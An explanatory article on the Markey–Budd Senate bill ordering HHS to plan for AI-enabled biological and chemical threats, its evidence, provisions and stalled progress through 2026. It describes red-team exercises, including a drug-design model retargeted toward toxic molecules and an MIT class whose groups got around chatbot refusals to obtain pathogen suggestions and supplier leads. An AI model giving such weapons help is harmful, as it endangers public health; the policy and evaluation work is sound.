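# The Markey–Budd Senate bill on AI-enabled biological and public health threats

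## Why two senators wanted a plan for AI and biological threats in 2023

The *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2023) (the strategy bill) is a short US Senate bill. It would order the federal health department to write a plan for the possible misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) to threaten public health, particularly with biological or chemical weapons. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced it on 18 July 2023 as S. 2346, with Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, as cosponsor. The two senators announced a companion measure the same day, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (the risk assessment bill). The Senate sent the strategy bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee), of which both men were members, and LegiScan's page on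 the bill (2023) lists no action after that. Budd and Markey tried again in February 2025 with S. 501, a Senate bill of the same title (2025). Neither version has become law.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, would write the plan. Within HHS, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response leads preparation for and response to health emergencies. It manages the national stockpile of emergency medicines and supplies, and it pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs that have little commercial market. Officials use the abbreviation ASPR for both the office and its head, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response. Congress created the post in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 (PAHPA), the main federal law on health emergencies. PAHPA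 needs periodic renewal, and parts of it were due to lapse at the end of September 2023. The HELP Committee was therefore already working on emergency health law when the two senators introduced their bills, and it took up a renewal two days later.

### Chatbots and design tools

The warnings behind the bill concern two kinds of software. One is the large language model (LLM), the system inside a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Developers train it on a huge collection of internet text to predict the next word, then adjust it with human ratings so that it gives answers people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with GPT-4 in March 2023, describes both stages, as well as training the model to refuse some dangerous requests.

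The other kind is the specialised design tool, which scientists train on biological or chemical data. It generates candidate proteins or molecules rather than explanations like a chatbot's.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, June 2023) explains why the difference between chatbots and biological design tools matters. A chatbot mostly spreads existing knowledge. It can explain a technical field to a newcomer and perhaps help when an experiment goes wrong, so it could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. A biological design tool mainly helps experts, and might one day help a state programme or a well-funded group create a pathogen worse than anything in nature. Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, considered the chatbot risk urgent and the design-tool risk less defined, since the design tools of 2023 could only produce proteins with fairly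 simple functions. Sandbrink also argues that AI changes the outlook for biological weapons more than for chemical ones, because a poison does not spread from person to person.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, although its lead researcher had a doctorate in virology and access to the relevant written protocols. Sandbrink attributes the failure to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that written instructions leave out. An AI assistant that answers questions during the work might supply some of it. Sandbrink left open whether advice in words could do enough for people with little laboratory experience, and most of the disagreement in 2023 was about that question. Sandbrink also warns that if chatbots make a biological attack look easy, more people may try one. By Sandbrink's account, al-Qaeda began serious work on anthrax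 only after American officials had talked publicly about the risk of bioterrorism.

A handful of rich companies build the leading chatbots and can limit access to them, while university groups and firms of all sizes publish design tools openly. The number of these tools has since grown quickly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

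### What researchers had reported by July 2023

The oldest exercise the senators cited involved a design tool, and chemistry rather than biology. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses machine learning to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to discuss how such software could be misused. The staff said they had never thought about this. Their program invents molecules and scores them, rewarding a predicted medical effect and penalising predicted toxicity. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins changed it to reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Others were new, and the model predicted that many of these would be more toxic than the known agents.

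The four published the result in 2022 but withheld the details of the method. Officials noticed the paper, and Ekins lists a White House session in March 2022, an invitation from a Pentagon agency and a phone call from the FBI in his slide presentation, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

All 40,000 molecules existed only on a computer, and the company made and tested none of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concluded that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design program, but not that any particular structure was toxic. Critics at the time thought even the first finding was oversold. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American for *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that past programmes had repeatedly shown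 how things that look possible in theory fail in practice. She thought regulation might be premature without evidence that the technology could readily help someone build a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical agents the world already has. Urbina and Ekins answered that they meant the work as a first step in drawing attention to misuse.

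OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test early versions of GPT-4, its chatbot model, on many subjects. Some of them examined whether it could give useful information to people seeking nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to make such a weapon, because an attacker would also need materials and equipment that are hard to get. Many answers were too vague to use, proposed impractical solutions or contained mistakes that could set an attacker back, and longer answers were less accurate. The testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances.

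The testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same set of questions, and in some cases using the model saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI judged that the information would most help people without formal scientific training. The company said its safeguards had reduced the risks in the public version but that many risks remained.

The third exercise got the most attention. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was run in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) course called "Safeguarding the Future". ("Dual-use" research or technology can serve both good and harmful ends.) Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, leaving out anyone with graduate training in the sciences. Each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including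 GPT-4, would help a non-expert cause a pandemic.

The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and outlined how laboratories produce such viruses. They also pointed the groups to published protocols, suppliers with weak checks on their customers, and outside laboratories that do work for people who lack the skills. The chatbots occasionally refused requests from two groups, which got around the refusals, and never refused the third. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-capable agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them. They recommended outside testing of models before release, removal of the most dangerous papers from training data, and universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Those proposals are aimed at AI developers and DNA suppliers, while the senators' bill is addressed to a health department.

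### How much did the AI add?

None of these exercises properly measured what researchers now call uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available help, such as a web search. To measure it, a researcher would give the same task to two similar groups, one with a chatbot and one without, and compare how far each got. The MIT exercise had no second group, and its participants could use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so it is hard to tell what the chatbots contributed. The participants had also heard experts talk about biological risk earlier in the course, so they were not entirely uninformed.

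Soice and colleagues conceded that their work was "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", without detailed records or repeated prompts. They wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, that none of the four suggested pathogens was especially likely to cause one if deliberately released, and that the chatbots had missed an important obstacle. But they attributed these shortcomings mainly to the scarcity of public information about viruses that would work, and only secondarily to the software's limits. If they were right, a scientific discovery could suddenly make the same chatbots much more dangerous. The exercise could not test this explanation because no participant tried to make anything. In June, Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) distinguished identifying or designing a virus on a screen from engineering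 it in a laboratory and releasing it.

OpenAI came closer to measuring uplift because its testers compared GPT-4 with search engines. But the company did not say how many questions they asked or how they scored the answers, and hours saved on reading are a poor measure of the ability to build a weapon. Several specialists who spoke to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* doubted that the added danger was large. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do ...*, quoted Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had spent about ten hours testing the model and "didn't think it was that scary". John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, was not sure that research is the biggest obstacle for someone seeking such a weapon. He worried more about the design-tool risk, in which a state uses AI directly to find harmful compounds.

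A few months later Science Business reported the same split among biologists. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists said that turning an AI system's suggestions into anything real takes laboratory skill that the average person lacks and would need years to acquire. Oliver Crook, who builds design tools at Oxford, was less worried about novices than about trained scientists gaining access to fields outside their own.

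On balance, the evidence in mid-2023 was a weak measure of present danger but a better reason to investigate further. Chatbots had quickly gathered scattered information for people without training, and their safeguards had been easy to get around. Nobody yet knew how much this mattered in a laboratory, and controlled uplift studies came only later.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July that within two to three years there was "a substantial risk" of AI systems supplying all the missing knowledge for a large-scale biological attack. This well-known warning cannot have prompted Budd and Markey's bills, which they had introduced a week earlier. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, based the warning on six months of work with biosecurity experts, who had found that existing systems could fill in some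 of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He also mentioned that Anthropic had recently briefed government officials, and that Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had raised similar concerns before the Senate on 8 March, so the idea was circulating in Washington that spring. The senators' own announcements mention neither man.

### The announcement of 18 July

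The classroom exercise had reached Markey's office within weeks. On 22 June, Markey and Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. They asked for a detailed technology assessment of the harms of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and similar content (Senator Markey's office, 2023). Biological weapons were a small part of the request. Much of the letter is about scams, faked images, racial and sexual stereotypes, the treatment of data workers and the energy use of data centres, and only one of its thirteen questions concerns risks of injury, death or human extinction. But in one sentence the senators wrote that AI could help create chemical and biological weapons, citing in a footnote both the MIT paper and press coverage of the drug-discovery exercise. GAO agreed to do the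 study, as FedScoop reported in *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. A resulting report, published in April 2025, had "Environmental and Human Effects" in its title, and Senator Markey's office (2025) praised its findings on the environment.

Senator Markey's office (2023) presented the two Markey–Budd bills on 18 July as a response to increasing warnings that AI could let people with limited technical knowledge design dangerous weapons. Markey said Washington had "fallen behind before" on the risks of new technologies, and that Americans would live with the consequences for decades if it did so again. He called health security a nonpartisan matter of national security. Budd said the country "may face the real prospect" of AI-generated biological or chemical weapons, and that the government should start preparing so that the threat would not catch it "flat-footed".

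Senator Budd's office discussed the evidence in more detail in its release, *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, citing the drug-discovery paper (which it dated to 2019, three years too early) and the MIT exercise as grounds for concern. It said the first had found that AI could quickly design highly toxic compounds, and the second that chatbots could help people without laboratory training develop viruses. It left out that the toxicity was only a prediction and that the students had developed no virus. It concluded more cautiously that the papers suggest "a potential" for AI to serve such ends. That is probably enough support for a bill that asks for a plan, but it would be weak support for restricting the software itself.

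Four organisations endorsed the risk assessment bill: the Federation of American Scientists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists praised the bill for identifying risks early. His support is consistent with his colleague Jeffery's doubts about amateurs, since a risk assessment is useful to people who disagree about the size of the risk. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, described a broader danger that included accidents and natural outbreaks as well as engineered threats. Senator Markey's office listed no endorsers for the strategy bill.

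## What the bill would require

The strategy bill has two sections. The first only gives its title, and the second defines terms, requires the Secretary of HHS to write the strategy, and adds a line to ASPR's legal duties. The 2025 version has the same operative text.

The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from section 238(g) of the 2019 defence authorisation act, one of the yearly laws that set military policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) explains that the government had no official definition at the time. In section 238, Congress directed the Secretary of Defense to produce one and included its own definition for use only within that section.

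Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) sets out its five overlapping descriptions:

- systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learn from data
- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception, planning or communication
- systems designed to think or act like a human
- techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
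- systems designed to act rationally, including software agents and robots

Even this list may not be complete, because it opens with the word "includes", as Aspen Digital's page on the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* shows. It covers both chatbots and biological design tools, because both learn from data, and it sets no minimum level of capability or computing power. Such breadth does little harm in an order to write a plan, but it would cause trouble in a regulation, because companies would need to know whether the regulation applied to them.

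The Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to produce the strategy. If the bill had become law on the day Budd introduced it, the strategy would have been due in mid-January 2024. The strategy would address misuse of AI that threatens national health security, meaning the country's ability to prepare for, withstand and recover from events that threaten the population's health. The bill defines neither "misuse" nor "national health security". "Misuse" suggests a person with a harmful purpose, so the requirement probably does not cover a laboratory accident involving a design tool, or an AI system that causes harm without anyone intending it.

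While writing the strategy, the Secretary would have to consult "stakeholders", including developers of medical countermeasures and people who understand AI. Medical countermeasures are drugs, vaccines, tests and devices for use against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats or pandemics. The Secretary could also consult intelligence agencies, state health departments, hospitals or companies that sell synthetic DNA, but the bill does not require it.

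### The five required contents

The U.S. Senate's text of the bill lists five things that the strategy must contain, lettered A to E:

- A: a framework for public health preparedness and response that reduces the risks of AI misuse
- B: the Secretary's own duties, functions and preparedness goals, with metrics for judging success
- C: the gaps in public health capabilities that stand in the way of those goals
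- D: strategies for closing the gaps and strengthening emergency response
- E: strategies for reducing the risks themselves, covering at least "the development of biological weapons" and the design of viruses and bacteria that resist treatment, plus any other risks of AI misuse that the Secretary identifies

Items B to D are ordinary work for a health department. Item E is harder because HHS, which buys vaccines and advises hospitals, has limited influence over whether someone develops a weapon. Much of that depends on AI companies, DNA suppliers, the police and intelligence agencies. HHS can influence laboratories in some ways, such as through the conditions it attaches to research grants, but a serious answer to E would consist largely of actions that HHS needs others to take.

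Congress was already concerned about engineered resistance in 2004, when it passed a law that called for the head of GAO to assess technology that could enable antibiotic-resistant or bioengineered strains over the following ten years. The 2011 edition of the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* reproduces the law.

### Illustration: a bacterium designed to resist treatment

Suppose officials learn that a group with laboratory training is using a biological design tool to make a bacterium resistant to standard antibiotics. A strategy that met the bill's requirements would already contain something like the following.

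Under A, it would describe the stages of the problem, from the first warning through detection and treatment to recovery, and name the part of HHS that leads at each stage. Under B, it would assign the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to identify the strain, the Food and Drug Administration to authorise new tests and drugs in an emergency, and ASPR to distribute supplies. It would also set targets, such as the number of days from the first unexplained treatment failures to a laboratory answer, or the number of patients that reserve antibiotics could treat.

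Under C, HHS might admit that many hospital laboratories could not recognise an unfamiliar form of resistance, that few companies are developing new antibiotics, and that AI companies have no obvious contact at the department for reporting a suspicious user. Under D, it would propose remedies for the weaknesses in the health system, perhaps contracts for new drugs and a national exercise. Under E, it would describe arrangements with AI developers and DNA suppliers to make the bacterium harder to design and build.

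Nearly everything under A to D would be the same if the bacterium had evolved in a hospital. That is partly an advantage, since the same preparations would help against natural outbreaks. But HHS could also satisfy most of the bill by relabelling existing plans. To avoid this, the department would have to explain whether AI means it should expect more attempts, less warning, or organisms outside the lists of known threats that guide its purchases.

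### Chemical weapons

The bill does not mention chemical weapons, although both senators stressed them in their press releases. The general phrase about threats to national health security is broad enough to cover them, and the Secretary could add them under the last part of item E, but a strategy could comply without addressing them.

The countermeasure definitions help only a little, because the bill uses the three terms only to describe whom the Secretary must consult. In the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare*, a "qualified countermeasure" is a priority drug, biological product or device against a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, or a toxin, that might cause an emergency affecting national security. A "security countermeasure", under the Code's section on *Strategic National Stockpile and security countermeasure procurements*, covers much the same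 range, but only for agents that the Department of Homeland Security has identified as a material threat. The Code's section on *Targeted liability protections for pandemic and epidemic products and security countermeasures* confines the term "qualified pandemic or epidemic product" to pandemics and epidemics. The maker of a nerve-agent antidote would therefore count as a relevant stakeholder, even though the strategy need not mention nerve agents.

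Sandbrink's argument that AI matters more for biological weapons than for chemical ones would justify putting biology first, but the press releases do not mention it.

### Delivery to Congress and ASPR's new duty

The Secretary would give the strategy to the HELP Committee, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and other committees with jurisdiction, "in a manner that does not compromise national security". Some secrecy is sensible, because a list of gaps in the country's defences could help an attacker. The bill neither requires nor forbids a public version.

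The last part of the bill would amend section 2811 of the *Public Health Service Act* (2025), which lists ASPR's duties. Subparagraph (b)(4)(D) makes ASPR responsible for "integrated policy coordination and strategic direction" before, during and after public health emergencies. This responsibility currently covers federal responses under the National Response Plan, the government's general disaster plan, and under a separate national plan for cyber incidents. The bill would add responses covered by the new AI strategy.

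The amendment might add little in practice, because ASPR already has to coordinate the response to any public health emergency, including one caused by an AI-designed pathogen. It would matter more before an emergency, by making clear that preparing for AI misuse is ASPR's job and not only that of security agencies. But if HHS never wrote the strategy, or wrote a vague one, ASPR would have little to coordinate.

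### What the bill leaves out

The bill provides no money, even for writing the strategy, and does not authorise any future funding. It places no duties on AI developers and contains no penalties, even for HHS if it misses the deadline. HHS could not require a company to test a model, restrict access to it or hand over safety test results, so its knowledge of what current systems can do would depend on voluntary cooperation and on other agencies.

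The bill would also require only one strategy, with no updates. That is a serious weakness because AI changes quickly. A plan written in late 2023 would have described the risks of GPT-4 and the design tools of that year. By contrast, HHS must already send Congress a National Health Security Strategy, its general plan for health emergencies, every four years, along with an implementation plan and an evaluation of progress.

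The companion measure, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, fills some of these gaps. It would directly require ASPR to assess whether advances in AI could help develop "novel pathogens, viruses, bioweapons, or chemical weapons", whether intentionally or not. This work would be part of ASPR's existing duty to maintain a current assessment of national security threats with intelligence, defence and other officials. The bill also names large language models and open-source models. Developers publish open-source models for others to download and modify, which makes them harder to restrict after release.

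Besides assessing the risk, ASPR would have to carry out "strategic initiatives or activities" to address it. These may include monitoring biological risks that could cause sudden, extraordinary loss of life and lasting damage to societies. They may also include adding a summary of the assessment to the National Health Security Strategy, which HHS already has to write every four years, though ASPR could leave the summary out. The four-year cycle began in 2018, so the 2026 edition was the first due after the senators introduced their bills.

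Neither bill requires the risk assessment to come first and the strategy to respond to it, although the two measures would fit together well that way. The strategy would be due in 180 days, while the assessment has no deadline, so HHS could finish the strategy before ASPR had determined how large the danger was.

### The cybersecurity order of 2019

Most of the strategy bill's wording comes from section 703 of the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Advancing Innovation Act of 2019*, the law through which Congress last renewed PAHPA. That section addresses cyberattacks that threaten national health security. Budd and Markey's bill follows it closely, including its title, but replaces "cybersecurity" with "artificial intelligence".

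| | Section 703 (2019) | Strategy bill (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 18 months | 180 days |
| Consultation | No requirement | Countermeasure developers and people who understand AI |
| Overall framework | No requirement | Item A |
| Duties, goals and metrics | Required | Item B, which adds goals for reducing risk |
| Gaps in capabilities | Required | Item C, nearly the same words |
| Strategies to close the gaps | Required | Item D, nearly the same words |
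| Strategies to reduce the threat itself | No requirement | Item E |
| Delivery | To committees, without compromising national security | The same |
| ASPR's duties | Adds responses under the national cyber incident plan | Adds responses under the AI strategy |

The additions make the AI version more ambitious. Section 703 told HHS to prepare for and respond to cyberattacks, while the strategy bill would also have it work on prevention, in a third of the time. The amendments to ASPR's duties also differ. The cybersecurity amendment refers to a national plan that exists under a separate law, so it has content regardless of what HHS does, whereas the AI amendment refers only to the strategy that HHS would write.

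HHS's cybersecurity strategy was due on 24 December 2020. There appears to be no public copy of it or public record that HHS delivered it. When the order was new, the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity linked it to a dispute over HHS's restructuring of its centre for cyber-threat warnings, in *HHS response office tasked with clarifying cybersecurity roles*. ASPR's web page on the *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Advancing Innovation Act (PAHPAIA)* doesn't mention the strategy, but the page only summarises the law's main programmes, and HHS may have given the document to the committees privately, as the law allowed. The deadline also fell in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when ASPR had more urgent work. Still, outsiders cannot tell whether HHS complied, and the strategy bill would allow the same uncertainty.

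GAO has published much more about HHS's cybersecurity work in those years. *Cybersecurity* (2021) came out six months after the deadline, and its published summary does not mention the strategy. GAO found that HHS had clearly defined what each of its offices did, but that coordination between them was weaker. One HHS centre was supposed to pass warnings to hospitals and companies, but it did not routinely receive information from another centre that analysed threats. GAO also assessed seven HHS working groups against seven good practices for collaboration. All the groups followed four, but two groups fell short on defining and tracking outcomes, one on clarifying responsibilities, and one on keeping written agreements up to date.

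GAO made seven recommendations, four of them to ASPR. By April 2025 HHS had completed six. It had no timetable for the seventh, which was to update the charter of a working group that HHS shares with industry.

In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments, causing an estimated $874 million in losses and disrupting care across the country. In November, GAO's *Healthcare Cybersecurity* (2024) reported that HHS had not shown that it was tracking whether hospitals adopted the recommended protections against such attacks, or that it had evaluated which kinds of help worked best. HHS had also not fully assessed the risks from internet-connected equipment across the health sector.

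### Would a required plan change anything?

A sceptic could argue that the strategy bill would produce little more than a document, which would not provide any laboratories, drugs or AI specialists that HHS may lack. HHS can already plan for AI misuse without a new law. ASPR must already keep a current assessment of security threats and run yearly exercises, including some based on unknown threats that have no countermeasure. HHS must also report to Congress every year on its readiness for biological and chemical threats.

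The bill's supporters could reply that an agency can meet general duties without examining a new problem closely, whereas a specific order makes someone responsible for doing so by a set date. The order obliges HHS to define success and to admit in writing what it cannot do, which gives members of Congress something to question the Secretary about and a basis for spending money later. It also costs little, which suits a risk as uncertain as this one was in 2023.

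Section 703 is the closest thing to a test of this argument, and the result is discouraging. Congress ordered metrics and a list of gaps in 2019, but five years later GAO still found that HHS did not measure important parts of its performance or know where some of the gaps were. This is only one case, and GAO was not evaluating the section 703 strategy itself. HHS had defined its offices' roles well by 2021, as section 703 required, but older laws and a presidential directive required much of the same work, so section 703 may have contributed little.

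GAO's recommendations seem to have had more effect than the order to write a strategy, though some took nearly four years. In each one, GAO identified a particular failing and told the Secretary which official should fix it, and it published HHS's progress. The strategy bill has no equivalent. HHS would choose its own metrics, and nobody would have to check the results. The list of gaps might not reach the appropriations committees, which control spending, because the bill does not name them. Those committees do receive HHS's yearly readiness report.

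As supporters say, a plan can assign responsibility and expose weaknesses, but only if someone outside HHS reads it and keeps asking about it. A public summary, an update every two years and a GAO review would have made that more likely at little cost. Without these provisions, the bill would probably have given a few congressional staff a useful briefing, and any further effect would have depended on whether they kept following up.

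## What happened to the bill in Congress, 2023 to 2026

After Budd introduced S. 2346 on 18 July 2023, the HELP Committee held no recorded hearing or vote on it. The bill lapsed on 3 January 2025, when the two-year Congress ended. Most bills end this way, and the lack of action does not by itself show that anyone opposed it. Two days after Budd introduced the bill, the committee did act on the same subject as part of a much larger bill.

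The larger bill was S. 2333, the renewal of PAHPA. Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, had introduced it, also on 18 July, with Mitt Romney, Bernie Sanders and Bill Cassidy. Sanders chaired the HELP Committee and Cassidy was its senior Republican. The committee approved the renewal 17 to 3 on 20 July.

Small bills rarely get their own time on the Senate floor. But Congress has a reason to act when a law is due to expire, and the senators who manage its renewal can add related proposals. The cybersecurity order of 2019 became law this way, as a section of the previous PAHPA renewal. Budd and Markey both sat on the committee writing the next renewal, so their best chance was to get their AI proposals into it.

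Markey partly succeeded. The Office of Sen. Edward Markey (2023) announced on 20 July that the renewal included his language on extreme weather, synthetic DNA and AI. It said the AI provision came from the risk assessment bill and did not claim that the renewal included any of the strategy bill. In the same release, the office described both AI bills as directing ASPR to carry out risk assessments, although only one would have done so.

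### The study in section 407

The AI provision is section 407 of the U.S. Senate's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness and Response Act* (2023), the version of S. 2333 that the committee sent to the full Senate. The section would have given HHS 45 days to seek a contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government on science. The National Academies would have studied how the "current or prospective use or misuse" of AI could make the country's health security more vulnerable.

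The study had to include:

- an assessment of the risks from technical advances in AI, including risks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- a description of what HHS and other agencies could do, and were responsible for doing, to find and reduce those risks
- a summary of federal work already under way
- any current or expected gaps in those roles and capabilities
- recommendations for improvement

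The National Academies would have had two years from the date of the contract to report to the HELP Committee and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Within another year, HHS would have had to tell the same committees what it had done about the risks identified in the study.

| | Risk assessment bill | Strategy bill | Section 407 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | ASPR | Secretary of HHS | National Academies, then HHS |
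| Deadline | None | 180 days | Two years for the study, one more for HHS |
| Weapons covered | Biological and chemical | Biological; others if the Secretary chooses | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Open-source models | Named | Not named | Named |
| Measures of success | No requirement | Required | No requirement |
| Action by HHS | "Strategic initiatives or activities" | Strategies to reduce the risks and close gaps | A report on actions taken |

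Section 407 resembles the risk assessment bill. Both start with an assessment, name large language models and open-source models, and go beyond deliberate misuse. But the committee gave the work to outside experts instead of ASPR and dropped the duty to act on the findings. The study's list of responsibilities and gaps is closer to items B and C of the strategy bill, but it shares none of their wording. Describing an agency's responsibilities is also much easier than setting goals for it and measuring whether it meets them. HHS could have met the last requirement by reporting that it had done very little.

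The committee put the work in a sensible order, which the two Markey–Budd bills had not done. Experts would study the danger first, and HHS would then respond to their findings. But this would take longer. If S. 2333 had become law on 30 September 2023, when parts of PAHPA expired, and HHS had signed the contract on the 45th day, the department's own report would have been due in mid-November 2026. The strategy bill, if enacted on the same day, would have required a strategy by the end of March 2024.

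Section 407 also provided no money for the AI study, so HHS would have had to pay for it from its existing budget. Another section of S. 2333 ordered a National Academies study of prizes as a way to encourage drug development, and authorised $3 million for it.

The committee also weakened Markey's proposal on synthetic DNA, removing most of its obligations. He and Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, had introduced a bill that would have required DNA suppliers to screen their products. Federal agencies and anyone spending federal money could have bought only from suppliers that complied. Section 405 of S. 2333 instead directed HHS to update its recommendations to suppliers on checking orders and customers, and to keep a list of worrying genetic sequences.

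Some of the renewal's other provisions did not mention AI but might have done more about AI-designed pathogens than the AI study. Section 401 would have widened the federal list of dangerous germs and toxins that laboratories need permission to hold. It would have added synthetic agents as virulent or toxic as a listed one, and agents carrying genetic code for a listed agent's harmful traits. HHS could have exempted agents that did not meet the existing criteria for the list. If someone used a design tool to copy the dangerous features of a known pathogen, the result could therefore have already been under federal control, though a truly new pathogen might still have fallen outside the list.

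The committee could also have addressed AI in the National Health Security Strategy, where the risk assessment bill would have included a summary of ASPR's findings. The Senate HELP Committee's summary of the renewal, *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness And Response Act (PAHPARA)*, lists changes to that strategy on medical readiness, the blood supply, places where infections spread easily, and natural disasters, but none on AI.

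### Why the renewal stalled

Sanders reported S. 2333 to the full Senate on 6 September 2023, less than four weeks before the deadline, but the Senate never voted on it.

The House worked on its own version as two bills, H.R. 4420 and H.R. 4421. According to the American Hospital Association, the Committee on Energy and Commerce approved both along party lines, with Democrats objecting that they did nothing about drug shortages. The Senate version included a part on shortages that would have required manufacturers to warn the government when a surge in demand threatened supplies. Even if both chambers had passed their bills, they would have had to settle that difference. The risk assessment bill also had a House companion, which did not become law either.

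Murphy (2026), in *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, attributes the delay to the size of the renewal, since PAHPA covers so many programmes, and to Congress putting other matters first, above all funding the government. Congress continued many of the programmes through temporary funding laws, which reduced the pressure to finish the renewal. Murphy, who writes for the association of state health officials, does not mention AI as a point of dispute.

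### The December 2024 package

The renewal came closest to passing in December 2024. Congress needed another temporary funding law before the holidays, and negotiators attached a long list of health measures to it, including a PAHPA title. According to a summary by NAACOS (2024), a health-care trade group, the package also included a ban on a pricing practice used by companies that manage Medicaid drug benefits, and extensions of extra Medicare payments for small hospitals and ambulance services.

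The table of contents of the PAHPA title listed no section on AI. A broader section could still have mentioned AI, but the separate requirement for a study had apparently been dropped. No public explanation has been found. The National Academies published a report on AI and biology in 2025, so the negotiators may have thought a second study was unnecessary.

By Murphy's account, members of President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the size and scope of the package, and Congress removed the PAHPA title along with many other provisions. The narrower law of 21 December funded the government until mid-March and extended some expiring health programmes by a few months. S. 2333 lapsed two weeks later, when the 118th Congress ended.

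Senators Ron Wyden and Bernie Sanders tried to revive the health measures on 6 March 2025 with S. 891, the U.S. Senate's *To extend expiring health provisions and improve health care delivery* (2025), which included a PAHPA renewal. The Senate Finance Committee's *Bipartisan Health Care Act Section by Section* (2025) shows that the bill's Medicaid and Medicare sections closely follow the December package, even in the end dates for several payments. The Senate sent S. 891 to the Finance Committee, and it did not become law.

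### The second attempt

Budd reintroduced the strategy bill as S. 501 on 10 February 2025, with Markey as cosponsor, and the Senate referred it to the HELP Committee, as it had before. The requirements for HHS were the same. If Congress had passed the bill that day, the strategy would have been due on 9 August 2025.

The case for the bill had hardly changed either. In *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, 2025), released the next day, Budd repeated his warning about being "caught flat-footed". His staff again cited the drug-discovery paper, still with the wrong date of 2019, and the MIT classroom exercise. The only new evidence was a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek could "provide instructions for a bioweapon attack". Like the older examples, the quoted claim included no measure of uplift.

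Markey was still the only cosponsor in August 2025, according to a bill tracker run by the American Institute of Physics. By June 2026 the Senate had taken no action on S. 501 since referring it to the committee, and the bill had no companion in the House. There is no sign of later action.

The two senators do not appear to have reintroduced the risk assessment bill. That is a little surprising, because it had four outside endorsers and a House companion, and it was the one the HELP Committee had drawn on. Perhaps they thought that others were now doing the assessment and that planning was still missing, though neither has said so publicly.

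### The PAHPA renewal in 2026

By early 2026, the renewal of PAHPA was more than two years overdue. Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and a doctor, took over the House effort and worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They asked interested groups for suggestions and planned to publish a bill that year.

In her February article, Murphy describes a discussion of PAHPA at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the organisations that had endorsed the risk assessment bill. Six speakers, including a senior ASPR official and the centre's director, talked about unsteady funding, stockpiles, supply chains and how much of the work the states should take over from the federal government. Murphy reports no remarks about AI. Her article summarises only one event, but it suggests that AI was not a priority for the people most closely involved in renewing PAHPA.

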